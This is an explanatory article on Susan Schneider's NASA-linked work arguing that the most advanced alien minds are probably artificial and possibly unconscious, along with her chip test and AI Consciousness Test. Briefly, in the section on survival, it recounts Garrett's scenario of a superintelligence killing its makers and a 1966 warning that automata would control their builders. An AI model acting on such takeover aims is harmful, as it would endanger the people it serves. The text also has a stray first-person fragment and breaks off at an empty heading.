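# Susan Schneider's work on AI and alien intelligence for NASA and the Library of Congress

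## What was the NASA and Library of Congress chair, and what did Schneider do in it?

Susan Schneider, an American philosopher of mind, took up the Baruch S. Blumberg chair in astrobiology at the Library of Congress in October 2019. The chair is a NASA-funded research residency of up to a year at the Library in Washington, D.C. Schneider argues that the most advanced minds in the universe are probably artificial and may not be conscious, and that humans should not advertise their presence to them. Most of this argument predates the chair, and a separate NASA-funded project makes the chronology harder to follow.

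Astrobiology is the study of the origin, evolution, distribution and future of life in the universe. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks for signals or other traces of technology, while Active SETI deliberately sends out strong signals so that others may find us. Consciousness, as Schneider uses the word, is the felt quality of experience, or what it is like to be a given being. A superintelligence outperforms humans in every domain, including science and social skill. A postbiological intelligence grew out of a biological species but now runs on artificial or radically altered hardware. Schneider needs separate arguments that an alien is conscious, superintelligent or postbiological, because a being can have one of these properties without the others. A species could replace its neurons with chips and become no more intelligent, and for all anyone knows a superintelligence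 might feel nothing.

### Who runs the chair, and who held it before

NASA and the Library set up the chair in fall 2011. Its namesake won the 1976 Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine for discovering the hepatitis B virus, directed the NASA Astrobiology Institute from 1999 to 2002, and sat on the council of scholars that advises the Librarian of Congress.

NASA funds the chair, and the Library's John W. Kluge Center runs the residency in consultation with the Astrobiology Institute, according to NASA's *New Library of Congress Chair in Astrobiology Starts Today*. The Kluge Center, established in 2000, aims to bring scholars together around the Library's collections and put them in touch with policymakers, according to the Library of Congress' *David Grinspoon Named the First Chair in Astrobiology* (2012). The Library solicits applications each year, and a panel that NASA and the Library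 appoint jointly reviews them, under the arrangement NASA announced in 2011.

Holders of the chair study what the science means for people rather than running experiments, so a wide range of fields is eligible. NASA (2018) listed philosophy first among them when it advertised the 2019 chair, presumably the competition Schneider won. The suggested subjects included the law of governing other planets, the ethics of contaminating them, and definitions of life. Artificial intelligence was not listed, but a project on artificial minds fits well enough under the closest subject, life's "collective future", which included how human-directed activities might affect later evolution.

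NASA (2019) lists six holders of the chair before Schneider. David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist, came first and worked on the choices facing humanity now that human activity shapes the Earth. Steven Dick, an astronomer and former chief historian of NASA, studied how the discovery of alien life would affect society. Two historians of science followed. Nathaniel Comfort worked on genomics and the origin of life, and Luis Campos on the overlap between astrobiology and synthetic biology. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz worked on an inclusive framework for exploring Mars, and Bruce Clarke, a professor of literature and science, on the history of the Gaia theory, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system. None of the six was a philosopher by profession, but they did a good deal of philosophical work at the Library, and Dick's subject was close to Schneider's.

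### The 2014 talk

Schneider first took up the topic at Dick's symposium, *Preparing for Discovery*, which the Kluge Center hosted with the NASA Astrobiology Program on 18 and 19 September 2014. Scholars there considered the consequences of finding microbial, complex or intelligent life beyond Earth, and Schneider gave a talk called "Alien Minds".

Schneider wrote a *New York Times* piece about uploading the brain, "The Philosophy of 'Her'", prompted by Spike Jonze's film in which a man falls in love with a computer program. NASA read it and asked her to give a talk on the kinds of mind that aliens might have. "This is not something I'd thought about before, frankly," she told UConn Today, the university's news service, in *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA*. She drew on decades of debate in philosophy of mind about whether a machine can think or be conscious, and on the newer literature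 on superintelligence.

Schneider was speaking only about the most advanced civilisations, a narrower claim than some of the press coverage might suggest. She expected the first alien life to be discovered to be microbial. She was more confident about machine consciousness than she would later be. In the same interview, she said intelligence without consciousness was possible somewhere in the universe, but unlikely. Dick edited a book based on the symposium, *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), and Schneider's talk became one of its chapters.

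### The "NASA project"

Schneider's NASA research project was separate from the chair, though her biographies usually mention them together. An older version of her website, which lists *Artificial You* as due on 1 October, already links to an article in the magazine *Nautilus* about "her NASA project" and to a public television episode on the same work. The project was therefore under way, and had publicity, before the residency started.

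The best-documented candidate is a fellowship at the Center of Theological Inquiry (CTI), a nonprofit research institute in Princeton, New Jersey. In May 2015 NASA's astrobiology program awarded CTI $1.108 million to study the societal implications of astrobiology. That figure comes from the Freedom From Religion Foundation, which campaigns for the separation of church and state and objected to the award. CTI's final report, which NASA (2020) released in response to a freedom-of-information request, covers July 2015 to June 2017. The grant paid for six resident fellowships a year for two years, and the John Templeton Foundation added $1.7 million for another six a year, plus one non-resident fellow.

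Schneider's entry in the CTI member directory became public through the Freedom From Religion Foundation's *Unethical relationship between NASA-CTI officials and unconstitutional NASA grant* (2017), a letter of protest with the released records attached. Schneider's project was titled "Postbiological Intelligence in the Cosmos". Schneider planned a trade book and a series of academic papers, and described a work in progress called *The Singularity Papers*. Two of its chapters would argue that the most intelligent alien civilisations are probably superintelligent AI, and Schneider wanted to work out how humans might understand the way such a being thinks. Other chapters would attack the idea that the self is a kind of computer program. Schneider held that this does not follow even if the brain computes. In the entry, Schneider also raised the possibility that a superintelligence does all its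 processing "in the dark", with no inner experience.

Schneider's directory entry has no dates, but another fellow in the directory, the theologian Anne Marie Reijnen, called the inquiry "upcoming", which suggests the first intake, 2015–16. It is also unclear who funded Schneider's place. The protest letter treats all twelve scholars in the directory as working under NASA's grant, but six NASA fellowships and six Templeton fellowships in a single year also add up to twelve, and neither document matches scholars to funders. Templeton may therefore have funded her place in a programme that NASA co-financed. A NASA spokesperson told Snopes, for its article *Did NASA Fund Theological Research To Study How Humans Would React*, that CTI alone chose the scholars and that none of them worked for the agency.

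Most of the other fellows in Schneider's group were Christian theologians, and the protest letter singled out Schneider as the only fellow whose teaching and project were both free of theology. CTI's final report told NASA that the fellows had "eschewed speculation about extraterrestrial civilizations", but Schneider's project was almost entirely speculation of that kind. Lucas Mix, an evolutionary biologist and priest in the same cohort, said in Patheos' *Lucas Mix on Life in the Cosmos* that the group occasionally speculated but mostly discussed things known or knowable in the near future.

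Biographies of Schneider differ on how long the project lasted. The Helix Center's speaker biography, *Susan Schneider*, gave two years while she held the chair. Later biographies give three, including those on Schneider's current website and in *Susan Schneider* from PRISM, an organisation for research into sentient machines. Two years matches the term of NASA's grant. The three-year figure might cover the whole CTI inquiry, which the John Templeton Foundation dates to 2015–18, or it might add the year at the Library to the two years of the grant, but both explanations are guesses. The biographies give no start date, host or grant number, so the link to Princeton is likely but inferred from the subject and timing.

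There is also little record of what the project produced. CTI credited Schneider with organising a panel on astrobiology and society, with the astrophysicist Adam Frank, at the American Philosophical Association's meeting in Seattle in April 2017. The other clear product is the *Nautilus* article, which Schneider herself linked to the project. The planned chapters on aliens presumably contributed to *Artificial You*, the trade book that did appear.

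### The book and the year at the Library

Schneider came to the Kluge Center in the spring of 2019 as a Distinguished Visiting Scholar, a separate appointment that preceded the Blumberg chair. There she finished *Artificial You: AI and the Future of Your Mind*, according to the Library of Congress' *25 for 25, "Artificial You"*. Princeton University Press published the book that October, the same month Schneider returned to take up the chair and continue her research on AI and mind design.

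*Artificial You* opens in 2045 in a shop called the Center for Mind Design. Customers can buy a "Human Calculator" implant for mathematics, "Zen Garden" for meditation, or "Hive Mind" for sharing the inner thoughts of people they love. Schneider asks how many of these a person can install before becoming someone else. The other half of the book is about machines. If a household android were conscious, making it clean without pay or consent could amount to slavery, so Schneider proposes tests to find out whether a machine is conscious. In both halves, she worries that people are about to redesign minds while understanding very little about what a mind, a self or consciousness is. She also applies these ideas to alien superintelligence, but most of the book concerns brains and computers on Earth.

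The residency's public events had a similar emphasis. Shortly before it began, Turello interviewed Schneider for the Kluge Center's blog in *Will AI Become Conscious?*. The introduction mentions her spring visit and her planned return in October as chair. On 10 December 2019 she was the guest on *Ask an Astrobiologist*, a monthly live NASA programme in which a scientist answers questions from the public. NASA's episode list (2025) gives the title as "Artificial Intelligence & the Nature of Life". The Library held a free public author salon with her in its Madison Building on 30 January 2020. The Library of Congress' *You Are Invited to a Author Salon with Susan Schneider* advertised a discussion of what AI can and cannot achieve and of the danger of tinkering with minds, but did not mention life on other planets.

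Schneider returned to aliens most clearly in September 2020, on NASA's podcast *Gravity Assist*. In the episode description, preserved in a repost of NASA's *Gravity Assist* (2020), the agency set out the position much as she had in 2014. Any life in our own solar system is most likely microbial, but life elsewhere may have become much smarter than us, and the next step may be minds made of microchips and silicon instead of brains. NASA was willing to present this idea to a general audience under its own name, with attribution to Schneider.

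Outside the Library, Schneider went on a book tour. Before publication, her website announced appearances at Google, Seattle Town Hall and the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, among others. The current site lists the Google talk and a talk on *Artificial You* to members of Congress. Burks (2020), in *FAU Hires Leading Philosopher and Futurist*, wrote that Schneider had gone to Washington to "testify before Congress" on data privacy, technological unemployment and autonomous weapons. Florida Atlantic University's later profile, *Dr. Susan Schneider*, instead says that she met members and gave presentations on those topics. The later description is probably safer, because formal testimony is given at a particular hearing and neither account gives a committee or a date. Steven Dick, for example, appeared before a full House committee on 4 December 2013 while holding the same chair.

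Schneider's year in the chair is hard to link to a specific piece of scholarship. Dick's residency led to the symposium volume and a 2018 monograph. The most likely counterpart for Schneider is a book that was unfinished when her residency wound down. In July 2020 she told Burks that she was writing about the future of intelligent systems, including human enhancement, and the university later named W.W. Norton and Oxford University Press as the book's publishers. By then Schneider was moving from the University of Connecticut to a chair in philosophy at Florida Atlantic University. A photo caption with the announcement gives the Blumberg term as 2019–2020, though NASA was still using the title for her in September. The journalist David Baron held the chair in 2021, with a project on the "Mars craze" of around 1900. Lucas Mix, Schneider's colleague from the Princeton cohort, followed in July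 of that year, according to the Library of Congress' *Kluge Center Announces New Chairs in 2021*.

The *Nautilus* essay, which is probably how most people encounter these ideas, first appeared in December 2016, during the period of the Princeton grant and almost three years before Schneider took up the chair. It looks like work from the residency because the page is now dated 2020 and the byline lists the Blumberg chair.

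## Why does Schneider expect the most advanced aliens to be artificial?

In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) wrote that "the most sophisticated civilizations will be postbiological" and will tend to be superintelligent. Her claim covers only the most advanced civilisations, so the galaxy could still be full of microbes and other biological life. She returned to the argument in *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017), and the claim is still on her website as of 2026.

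Schneider doesn't always make the same claim. "I only claim that the most advanced civilizations will likely be post biological," she told UConn Today. But in the abstract of *Alien Minds*, as reprinted in her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, her prediction is about the civilisations that humans will encounter. If the galaxy held one silent artificial superintelligence and a thousand biological species that send signals, we would almost certainly hear from a biological species first, even though the most advanced mind was artificial.

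The narrower claim is also easier to meet than it sounds. If "advanced" means "intelligent", it is true as long as one civilisation somewhere has upgraded itself far enough.

### Who had argued it before

Schneider says others share the basic idea. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the reissue of her 2016 essay, she lists Paul Davies, Steven Dick, Martin Rees and Seth Shostak among them.

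Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, developed the argument from three premises. Intelligence elsewhere could be billions of years old, technological civilisations last more than a century and probably much longer, and cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution. Dick estimated the age of intelligence from the ages of stars. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, so if intelligence takes roughly five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, it first appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. The oldest intelligence in our galaxy would be four to five billion years old.

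For the third premise, Dick proposed an "Intelligence Principle": a society that can increase its intelligence will do so, and one that fails to puts itself in peril. He concluded that a civilisation more than 1,000 years past its first computers is almost certainly no longer biological, while one between 100 and 1,000 years past them may be a mixture of organism and machine. He then divided a biological phase of 1,000 years by a civilisation's lifetime of a billion years, and got one biological civilisation in a million. That figure depends heavily on the lifetime used, since 10,000 years would give one in ten.

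Davies, a physicist, made a similar case in *The Eerie Silence* (2010). Schneider opens her chapter with his view that the passing of biological intelligence is "very likely – in fact, inevitable", which the Black Science Fiction Society's *Alien Minds* also quotes. Shostak, a SETI astronomer, told Motherboard in *The dominant life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots* that he had bet dozens of astronomers a coffee that any alien signal would come from artificial life.

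Schneider told UConn Today that Davies, Shostak and Dick hadn't discussed superintelligence, and she sees this as her contribution. It's a smaller contribution than it sounds, because Dick had already described machines far more intelligent than humans that build better versions of themselves. He also quoted MacGowan and Ordway, who warned in 1966 that any society building highly intelligent automata must expect the automata to control it. But Schneider did bring in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the debate around it, and she used cognitive science to ask how such a mind might work, which her predecessors had mostly not done.

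### Older civilisations and the short window

Schneider's argument begins with age. She told UConn Today that humans are "galactic babies" because Earth is younger than most planets. Shostak gave Motherboard a statistical version of this argument. Any signal we receive must come from a civilisation at least as advanced as ours, and he conservatively assumed that the average civilisation uses radio for 10,000 years. Humans have had radio for about 130 years. If we found such a civilisation at a random point in its radio era, the chance that it had used radio for no longer than we have would be a little over 1 percent.

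Schneider's second premise, which she calls the short window observation, is that a society able to contact the cosmos is only a few hundred years from replacing biology with AI. According to *Preparing for alien life* (2014), several researchers at the 2014 symposium, including Shostak, proposed this. Shostak estimated fifty years from radio to computers and another fifty to a hundred from computers to AI. Schneider also pointed to brain implants then in development, and expected people to upgrade their brains with technology before switching to synthetic hardware altogether. A civilisation could therefore become artificial without its machines rebelling.

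The obvious objection to this argument is that it generalises from one planet. Schneider acknowledges this in the Nautilus essay, where she calls the human experience "the only example we have". Even that example is incomplete, because humans have built machines that might one day replace them but have not yet become postbiological.

Progress in AI has at least made the first part of the premise more plausible. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of AI research. Forecasts varied widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, while the median forecast from a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel was 2050 for a broadly similar milestone, assuming it comes this century. These dates would put such an AI roughly 135 to 155 years after radio, but neither forecast covers whether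 the civilisation that built it would give up biology.

### Why silicon

Schneider's third premise is that silicon is a better medium for thought than neurons. Her Nautilus essay gives the peak speed of a neuron as about 200 hertz (cycles per second), compared with gigahertz for the transistors in a microprocessor. One gigahertz is five million times faster than 200 hertz. Speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, since a brain runs billions of slow neurons at once, and Schneider granted in 2016 that the brain was still far more intelligent than any computer. But she argued that machines have much more room to improve, while skull size and the body's energy supply limit a brain.

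An AI can also copy itself to many places, keep backups, and survive conditions that would kill an organism, which matters most for travel between stars. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf made the same point in The Daily Beast's *Have aliens evolved into intelligent machines*, noting that living things cope badly with interstellar radiation and such long journeys. Dick added that a machine can pass everything it knows to its successor, whereas human children have to start again.

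Schneider goes further and imagines a galaxy-wide "computronium", with all the matter in the galaxy devoted to computation. A single mind of that size is hard to believe in, because a signal takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, notes that such delays limit how coherent a distributed superintelligence could be. The more modest advantages don't depend on a mind that large.

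Silicon may not be better than the brain on every measure. Peter Hankins, on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, suggested that the human brain may be the smallest and most economical way of doing what a human brain does. Hankins was writing about simulated people, but the same could be true of artificial minds in general. Schneider could accept this and still expect superintelligence, because a machine can be larger than a brain and use more energy.

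Schneider prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial". A species might become superintelligent by re-engineering its own neurons, and many people wouldn't call the result an AI. If silicon turned out to be a poor medium for minds, the most advanced aliens could still be postbiological in this sense.

### Survival and choice

The case for artificial aliens depends heavily on how long civilisations last. As an invented example, suppose that AI comes 200 years after radio and that every civilisation gives up biology as soon as it has AI. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years after radio is then biological for 2 percent of that time, and one that lasts a million years is biological for 0.02 percent. But one that lasts only 300 years is biological for two thirds of that time.

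Early deaths weaken Schneider's conclusion less than this suggests, because extinct civilisations are not among those that exist at any given time. If nine civilisations in ten die after 300 years, the tenth lasts a million, and new ones appear at a steady rate, only about 0.2 percent of those in existence at any moment are biological. Civilisations that refuse to become artificial make a much bigger difference. If all civilisations last a million years and one in ten never makes the transition, about 10 percent are biological at any moment, and longer lifespans for all of them would not lower that share.

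So an objection from extinction has to be severe to work. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so it destroys civilisations before they can spread to other planets. He estimates that they communicate for 100 to 200 years. In the example above, that period ends before the transition or just as it begins.

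Garrett describes two ways this could happen, and only the first counts against Schneider's view. In the first, competing groups hand military decisions to AI and start a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and the machines. In the second, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, but survives them, so the planet still ends up with postbiological intelligence. Garrett agrees that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so he has to rely on the lack of any sign of them to argue that such survivors are rare.

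*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) has a less abrupt model. On one set of assumptions, half of all civilisations have gone after about 700 years, and one in 10²⁴ is still communicating after 56,000. That is a risk of roughly 0.1 percent a year. If the clock starts at radio and the 200-year gap stays the same, about 82 percent of civilisations would still reach the transition, and about 82 percent of those alive at any moment would be past it. But none would be close to a million years old. Schneider told UConn Today that aliens might be "vastly smarter" than us insofar as they "survived their technological maturity", but under this model they wouldn't have had long to get smarter.

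Dick was more optimistic about survival, though no one has data that could settle the matter. He doubted that even a nuclear war would destroy civilisation everywhere, and cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 70 percent chance that ours lasts another five centuries.

Schneider has more difficulty with the possibility that civilisations refuse to become artificial. Dick acknowledged that moral objections might slow the transition, and mentioned Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. He expected such objections to fade over the long run as the Intelligence Principle took hold. The principle is most convincing when societies compete, because a society that holds back can lose to one that doesn't. A civilisation with a stable world government might have no rival to fear, and Dick admitted that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution,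 let alone one that could predict what aliens do. Scharf told The Daily Beast that a machine era is one path life could take, but isn't inevitable. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum also argued in 2009 that exponential growth may not be sustainable for intelligent civilisations, according to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII*.

Hankins makes a historical version of this objection. Egypt and China had two of the longest-lived cultures on Earth, and both were very stable. They made occasional advances but also gave up some of their achievements: the Egyptians stopped building pyramids after the Old Kingdom, and the Chinese abandoned their ocean-going junks. Only Western culture since the Renaissance has kept innovating for long, and Hankins thinks its five hundred years of innovation may be a "weird anomaly". Some alien civilizations may resemble ancient Egypt and have lived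 comfortably for millions of years without discovering electricity.

Those Egyptians don't count against the short window observation, because without electricity they never build a radio. They would make radio civilisations rarer, but they aren't evidence of what happens to a civilisation that does invent radio. Hankins also suggests that our descendants may never go much further than we have, which is a stronger objection. A species that stalled between radio and AI could stay biological for as long as it survived, and the 10 percent example shows how quickly such cases add up. But if every civilisation in a galaxy except one stalled, the most advanced mind there would still be a machine.

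Hankins closes by asking whether philosophers are going back to the belief that "armchair reasoning can tell us important truths about the world". I'd put the worry this way round

Anyone can do the arithmetic without any data, but only observation could show how long civilisations last and what they choose, and nobody has observed either.

### The missing signal

If the galaxy contains ancient, durable machines that are good at space travel, our failure to see any trace of them is odd. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, confidently expects superintelligence on Earth, but in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he concludes from the silence that aliens are probably not out there and that humans are in the lead. If he is right, Schneider's age premise would fail, at least for our part of the universe.

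Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, explains the silence without giving up the aliens. His model assumes that a civilisation's technology grows exponentially, and that our instruments can detect it only between a lower level K₁, below which its signals are too weak, and an upper level K₂, beyond which it uses technology we don't know how to look for. The time it spends in between is

τ = (1/α) × ln(K₂/K₁)

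where α is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the time technology takes to double. Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every 100 years, the civilisation is detectable for about 2,000 years. Doubling every 25 years cuts this to 500, and every five years to 100. For a postbiological civilisation that doubles its technology in a year or less, the window is about 20 years at most.

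Under Garrett's optimistic assumptions about how often life and technology arise, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times the number of years each one stays detectable. If that is 20 years, the average number is 0.2, so we should expect to see none. Our failure to detect any is therefore compatible with Schneider's view but doesn't support it, since we would also detect none if the galaxy were empty.

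Garrett's model also weakens the claim about encounters. Slow-growing civilisations stay detectable for longer, so searches are biased towards finding them. If the slow growers are mostly biological, the civilisations we detect could be too, contrary to Shostak's expectation. Garrett allows for exceptions, such as beacons built to run for millennia and huge structures that outlast their builders. Either could reveal a machine civilisation long after it had otherwise become undetectable.

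The model explains less about probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once a civilisation has advanced AI and autonomous industry, it is hard to explain why it wouldn't send out at least some quiet probes or archives. A rational AI might see no point in expanding, but one that wanted to preserve knowledge or study rare living worlds would have good reason to travel. Schneider's picture fits the silence only if these machines are rare, uninterested in expansion, or hard for us to notice.

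### How such minds might think

Schneider thinks we can say something about how a superintelligent alien would think if its designers started from a brain. She calls these minds "biologically inspired superintelligent aliens", or BISAs. According to Hankins, she expects them to be common because copying how a biological brain works is probably the quick way to build a conscious machine.

Hankins lists five tentative conclusions that she draws about them:

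- Studying the brain of the species that created a BISA can tell us about the BISA's own patterns of thought.
- A BISA may have viewpoint-invariant representations, meaning that it can recognise an object from any angle.
- Its thoughts will have a structure like language, with parts that it can recombine and nest inside one another without limit.
- It may have one or more global workspaces. In the theory that Schneider draws on, a global workspace is a hub that makes information available to many specialised processes at once.
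- We can understand its mind by functional decomposition, which means breaking it into parts and working out what each part does.

Hankins finds the second and third rather obvious, since a mind without them wouldn't be very bright. He also asks why a BISA would have several global workspaces, when a workspace is meant to be global. He adds that because programs can split, merge and copy themselves exactly, a BISA might not have an identity in the way a person does, and it might make no sense to ask whether two of them are the same individual. Schneider counts copying among the advantages of silicon, but it may also make these minds stranger than her list suggests.

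AI on Earth has only partly followed the route she describes. The neural networks behind today's leading systems borrow loosely from the brain, as Schneider notes of deep learning in the Nautilus essay, but their developers trained them largely on human writing and didn't reverse-engineer a brain. If aliens built AI the same way, their culture might tell us more about their machines than their biological brains would.

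Schneider suggests that some early superintelligences could also keep the goals of biological creatures, such as survival and reproduction. But they could rewrite themselves, and might quickly become unrecognisable. Some might choose to keep their makers' mental features, which would limit how far they could develop. Without that limit, an alien superintelligence could soon act in ways we couldn't understand.

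Schneider's conclusions about biologically inspired superintelligent aliens (BISAs) are most reliable for those that only recently developed from biological beings, but her premise about age implies that most did so long ago. A machine that has been redesigning itself for a million years may retain nothing of its original brain, unless it chose to.

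## Would a superintelligent alien be conscious?

A machine that keeps redesigning itself might lose the capacity to feel, or might never have had it. Schneider thought this unlikely in 2015, but by the end of 2016 she was taking it seriously.

### How the answer changed

Schneider writes in the abstract of "Alien Minds" that superintelligent aliens would probably, though not certainly, be conscious. She told UConn Today that she saw no scientific evidence for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on something special about our biology. It seemed to her that silicon neurons could communicate with ordinary neurons and mimic their properties, so a sophisticated enough robot could be conscious too. She admitted that an android like Data in *Star Trek* might behave as convincingly as a conscious being but have no inner life, and that nobody could ever rule this out because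 each of us knows consciousness only from the inside.

The question is only whether a superintelligent alien would have felt experience. Hankins, on Conscious Entities, contrasts felt experience with what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the kind that lets us solve problems and make plans. It's hard to see how anything could be superintelligent without access consciousness.

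In her December 2016 essay for Nautilus, Schneider no longer said that superintelligent aliens were likely to be conscious. Silicon chips and neurons both process information, but they might differ at the molecular level in ways that affect consciousness. Carbon seems to suit complex life better than silicon does, so chemistry might matter for consciousness too.

The comparison with life shows only that the difference between carbon and silicon could matter. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel cite chemists' explanation that silicon makes a poor backbone for living things because it forms long chains only in extreme cold, while the building blocks of those chains form only in high heat. A computer chip doesn't need to grow chains of molecules, so this problem is little evidence about whether a chip could feel.

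A better reason for doubt is that probably only another biological neuron could reproduce everything that affects how a neuron behaves. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels that respond differently to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on the structures inside, and blood flow and support cells also affect the neuron. Schneider had relied on the idea of silicon neurons in 2015, but by 2018 she and the philosopher Pete Mandik held that chips would never match neurons at the smallest scale, as David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel report in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021). This removes her best argument that silicon could be conscious, but it doesn't show that silicon can't be, since a chip that differs from a neuron might still support some other kind of experience.

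Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, called her position "wait-and-see". She thought it too early either to side with sceptics such as John Searle or to assume that sophisticated AI must be conscious. Consciousness might be an inevitable by-product of sophisticated computation, or the laws of nature might rule it out in machines. It might even occur in silicon but not in carbon nanotubes.

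### Who would build a conscious machine?

Schneider also argued in 2016 that the properties that make a machine intelligent may not be the ones that make it conscious. If so, building conscious machines might require "consciousness engineering", a deliberate effort to give them experience. She doubted that many builders would make the effort. Engineers were designing robots to look after the elderly in Japan, clean up nuclear reactors and fight wars. If such robots were conscious, their makers could face accusations of slavery and perhaps a ban on the technology, so a sensible company would look for designs that aren't conscious.

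This prediction is reasonable for companies on Earth but hard to extend to aliens. Builders can't reliably leave consciousness out unless they know what produces it, and Schneider said in 2019 that we don't know whether anyone could engineer it into or out of a machine. Aliens may also have no objection to conscious servants. And a species that becomes postbiological by upgrading its own brains, as Schneider expects many to do, isn't building servants and would have good reason to remain conscious if it could. Schneider also imagines a benevolent species that deliberately creates conscious "mindchildren".

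### The efficiency argument

Another of Schneider's arguments applies specifically to superintelligence. Only a small part of what a human brain does is conscious, and that part tends to deal with new tasks that need attention. An experienced driver on a familiar road hardly has to think about driving. A superintelligence would be an expert in every field and could search enormous databases at great speed, so it might never face a new task. In that case it could do everything without consciousness, and a machine that rewrites itself for efficiency might remove consciousness altogether. Schneider wrote in Nautilus that consciousness may be "a blip" on cosmological scales.

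But experts still face situations they can't predict. An experienced driver starts paying close attention when a child runs into the road. Mathematics never runs out of problems, and other superintelligences would be at least as hard to predict as the child. Schneider herself imagines malicious superintelligences infecting planetary AI systems with viruses. A machine that redesigns itself also has to deal with a mind it has never run before.

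A driver on a familiar road is still conscious. Practice frees her attention for other things, such as what to have for dinner. Schneider's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that a superintelligence would have nothing else to attend to.

It's also unclear what resources a machine would save by lacking experience. If experience helps handle new tasks, a machine without it needs something else to fill that role. If experience only accompanies certain kinds of processing and has no effect of its own, removing it while keeping the processing saves nothing.

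Schneider's more recent remarks make the link between consciousness and novelty look weaker still. In the 2025 Scientific American article *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, she predicted that chatbots would make new discoveries about the basis of human consciousness, but said this wouldn't mean they felt anything. If a machine can discover new things without experience, superintelligence without consciousness is possible. But such a machine would never have been conscious, so efficiency wouldn't explain its lack of consciousness.

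A mind that can choose its own design could eliminate its conscious experience, perhaps by accident. Whether it would do so on purpose depends on what it values, and a mind that enjoys feeling may not care about the drawbacks.

### The chip test

Schneider proposed two tests that might replace some of this speculation with evidence. The chip test checks whether a material such as silicon can support consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel describe the version in *Artificial You*:

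1. Engineers fit a chip that can do the work of one small brain region involved in conscious experience.
2. They temporarily suppress the region's own activity, so that the chip takes over.
3. The person introspects and reports whether any experience has gone missing.
4. If nothing has, the engineers move on to the next region, until the whole brain is silicon.

One failure would be weak evidence, because the engineers might have built or wired the chip badly. A long run of failures would suggest that silicon itself was the problem. In 2016 Schneider noted that companies were already developing brain chips for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, so some version of the test might happen in ordinary medicine. She thought engineers might eventually find that only a "chip" made from biological neurons works.

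Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the person's report may be worthless. Suppose one brain region normally hosts the feeling of thirst, and another part of the brain introspects by querying it. A well-made chip that replaces the first region will return the same response, so the person will sincerely report feeling thirsty whether or not they do. Schneider doesn't trust a fully silicon brain's claim to be conscious, and Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason for her to trust the reports of partly silicon brains at earlier stages of the replacement.

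One objection to the chip test, called the audience problem, is that people who already believe silicon can support consciousness don't need the test, and people who doubt it shouldn't accept the result. The objection is weaker when someone reports a loss of conscious experience, so the test may be better at ruling chips out than at confirming that they support consciousness.

### The AI Consciousness Test

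Schneider developed the AI Consciousness Test (ACT) with Edwin Turner, a Princeton astrophysicist. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* (2017), the two observe that nearly every adult quickly understands stories about minds swapping bodies, ghosts or life after death. They think that a being with no experience would find such ideas extremely hard to grasp, much as someone deaf from birth would struggle to appreciate a Bach concerto. So they would question a machine at increasing levels of difficulty:

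- whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self;
- how it handles scenarios such as body-swapping and an afterlife;
- whether it can discuss philosophical questions about consciousness;
- whether it invents concepts of this kind without human help.

The AI's answers mean little if it has read them somewhere, so Schneider and Turner would "box in" the AI, cutting it off from the internet and from any information about consciousness or neuroscience until the test is over. Passing counts as evidence of consciousness, but failing doesn't show that the AI lacks it, since an infant would also fail.

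It is hard to decide how much the boxed-in machine should know. One of Schneider's sample questions is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" To answer, the machine must know what survival means, and it probably needs words for fear or sadness too. But a clever machine might work out from those words what a conscious being would say. It could link deletion with death and death with sadness, then say it would be sad.

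Another problem with the ACT, Udell and Schwitzgebel write in Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, is that anyone who believes consciousness requires a biological brain could dismiss a pass as "mechanical theater". Bishop (2018) is one such doubter. In *Is Anyone Home?*, he calls the test "purely behavioral" and is sceptical in general that computation could produce consciousness. Still, the ACT would suit someone whose main worry is that machines merely repeat human talk, which is a large part of Schneider's own worry about chatbots.

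### Could we test an alien?

Neither test would be much use on an alien. The chip test examines a material by putting it inside a human brain. If we obtained alien hardware that worked there, we would learn that it can support human experience, but not what the alien feels. Aliens who had gradually replaced their own neurons would in effect have run the test on themselves, but we would have to rely on their report of the result.

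The ACT requires a shared language and a "box" that confines the subject and limits what it learns. Nobody could confine a superintelligence from another star or control what it had already learned. Schneider and Turner instead imagine humans finding the Zetas, a sophisticated silicon-based life form, on another planet. They suggest it would be reasonable to judge the Zetas conscious if they wondered about an afterlife or mourned their dead. No box would be needed, because the Zetas couldn't have got these ideas from us.

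A postbiological alien could have got its ideas about consciousness from its biological ancestors. If those ancestors were conscious and left behind a large literature about the soul, their machines could repeat it as fluently as a chatbot repeats ours. A test that relies on isolating the machine from such ideas would have to keep out what every conscious species has said about consciousness, including extinct species.

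### The Copernican argument

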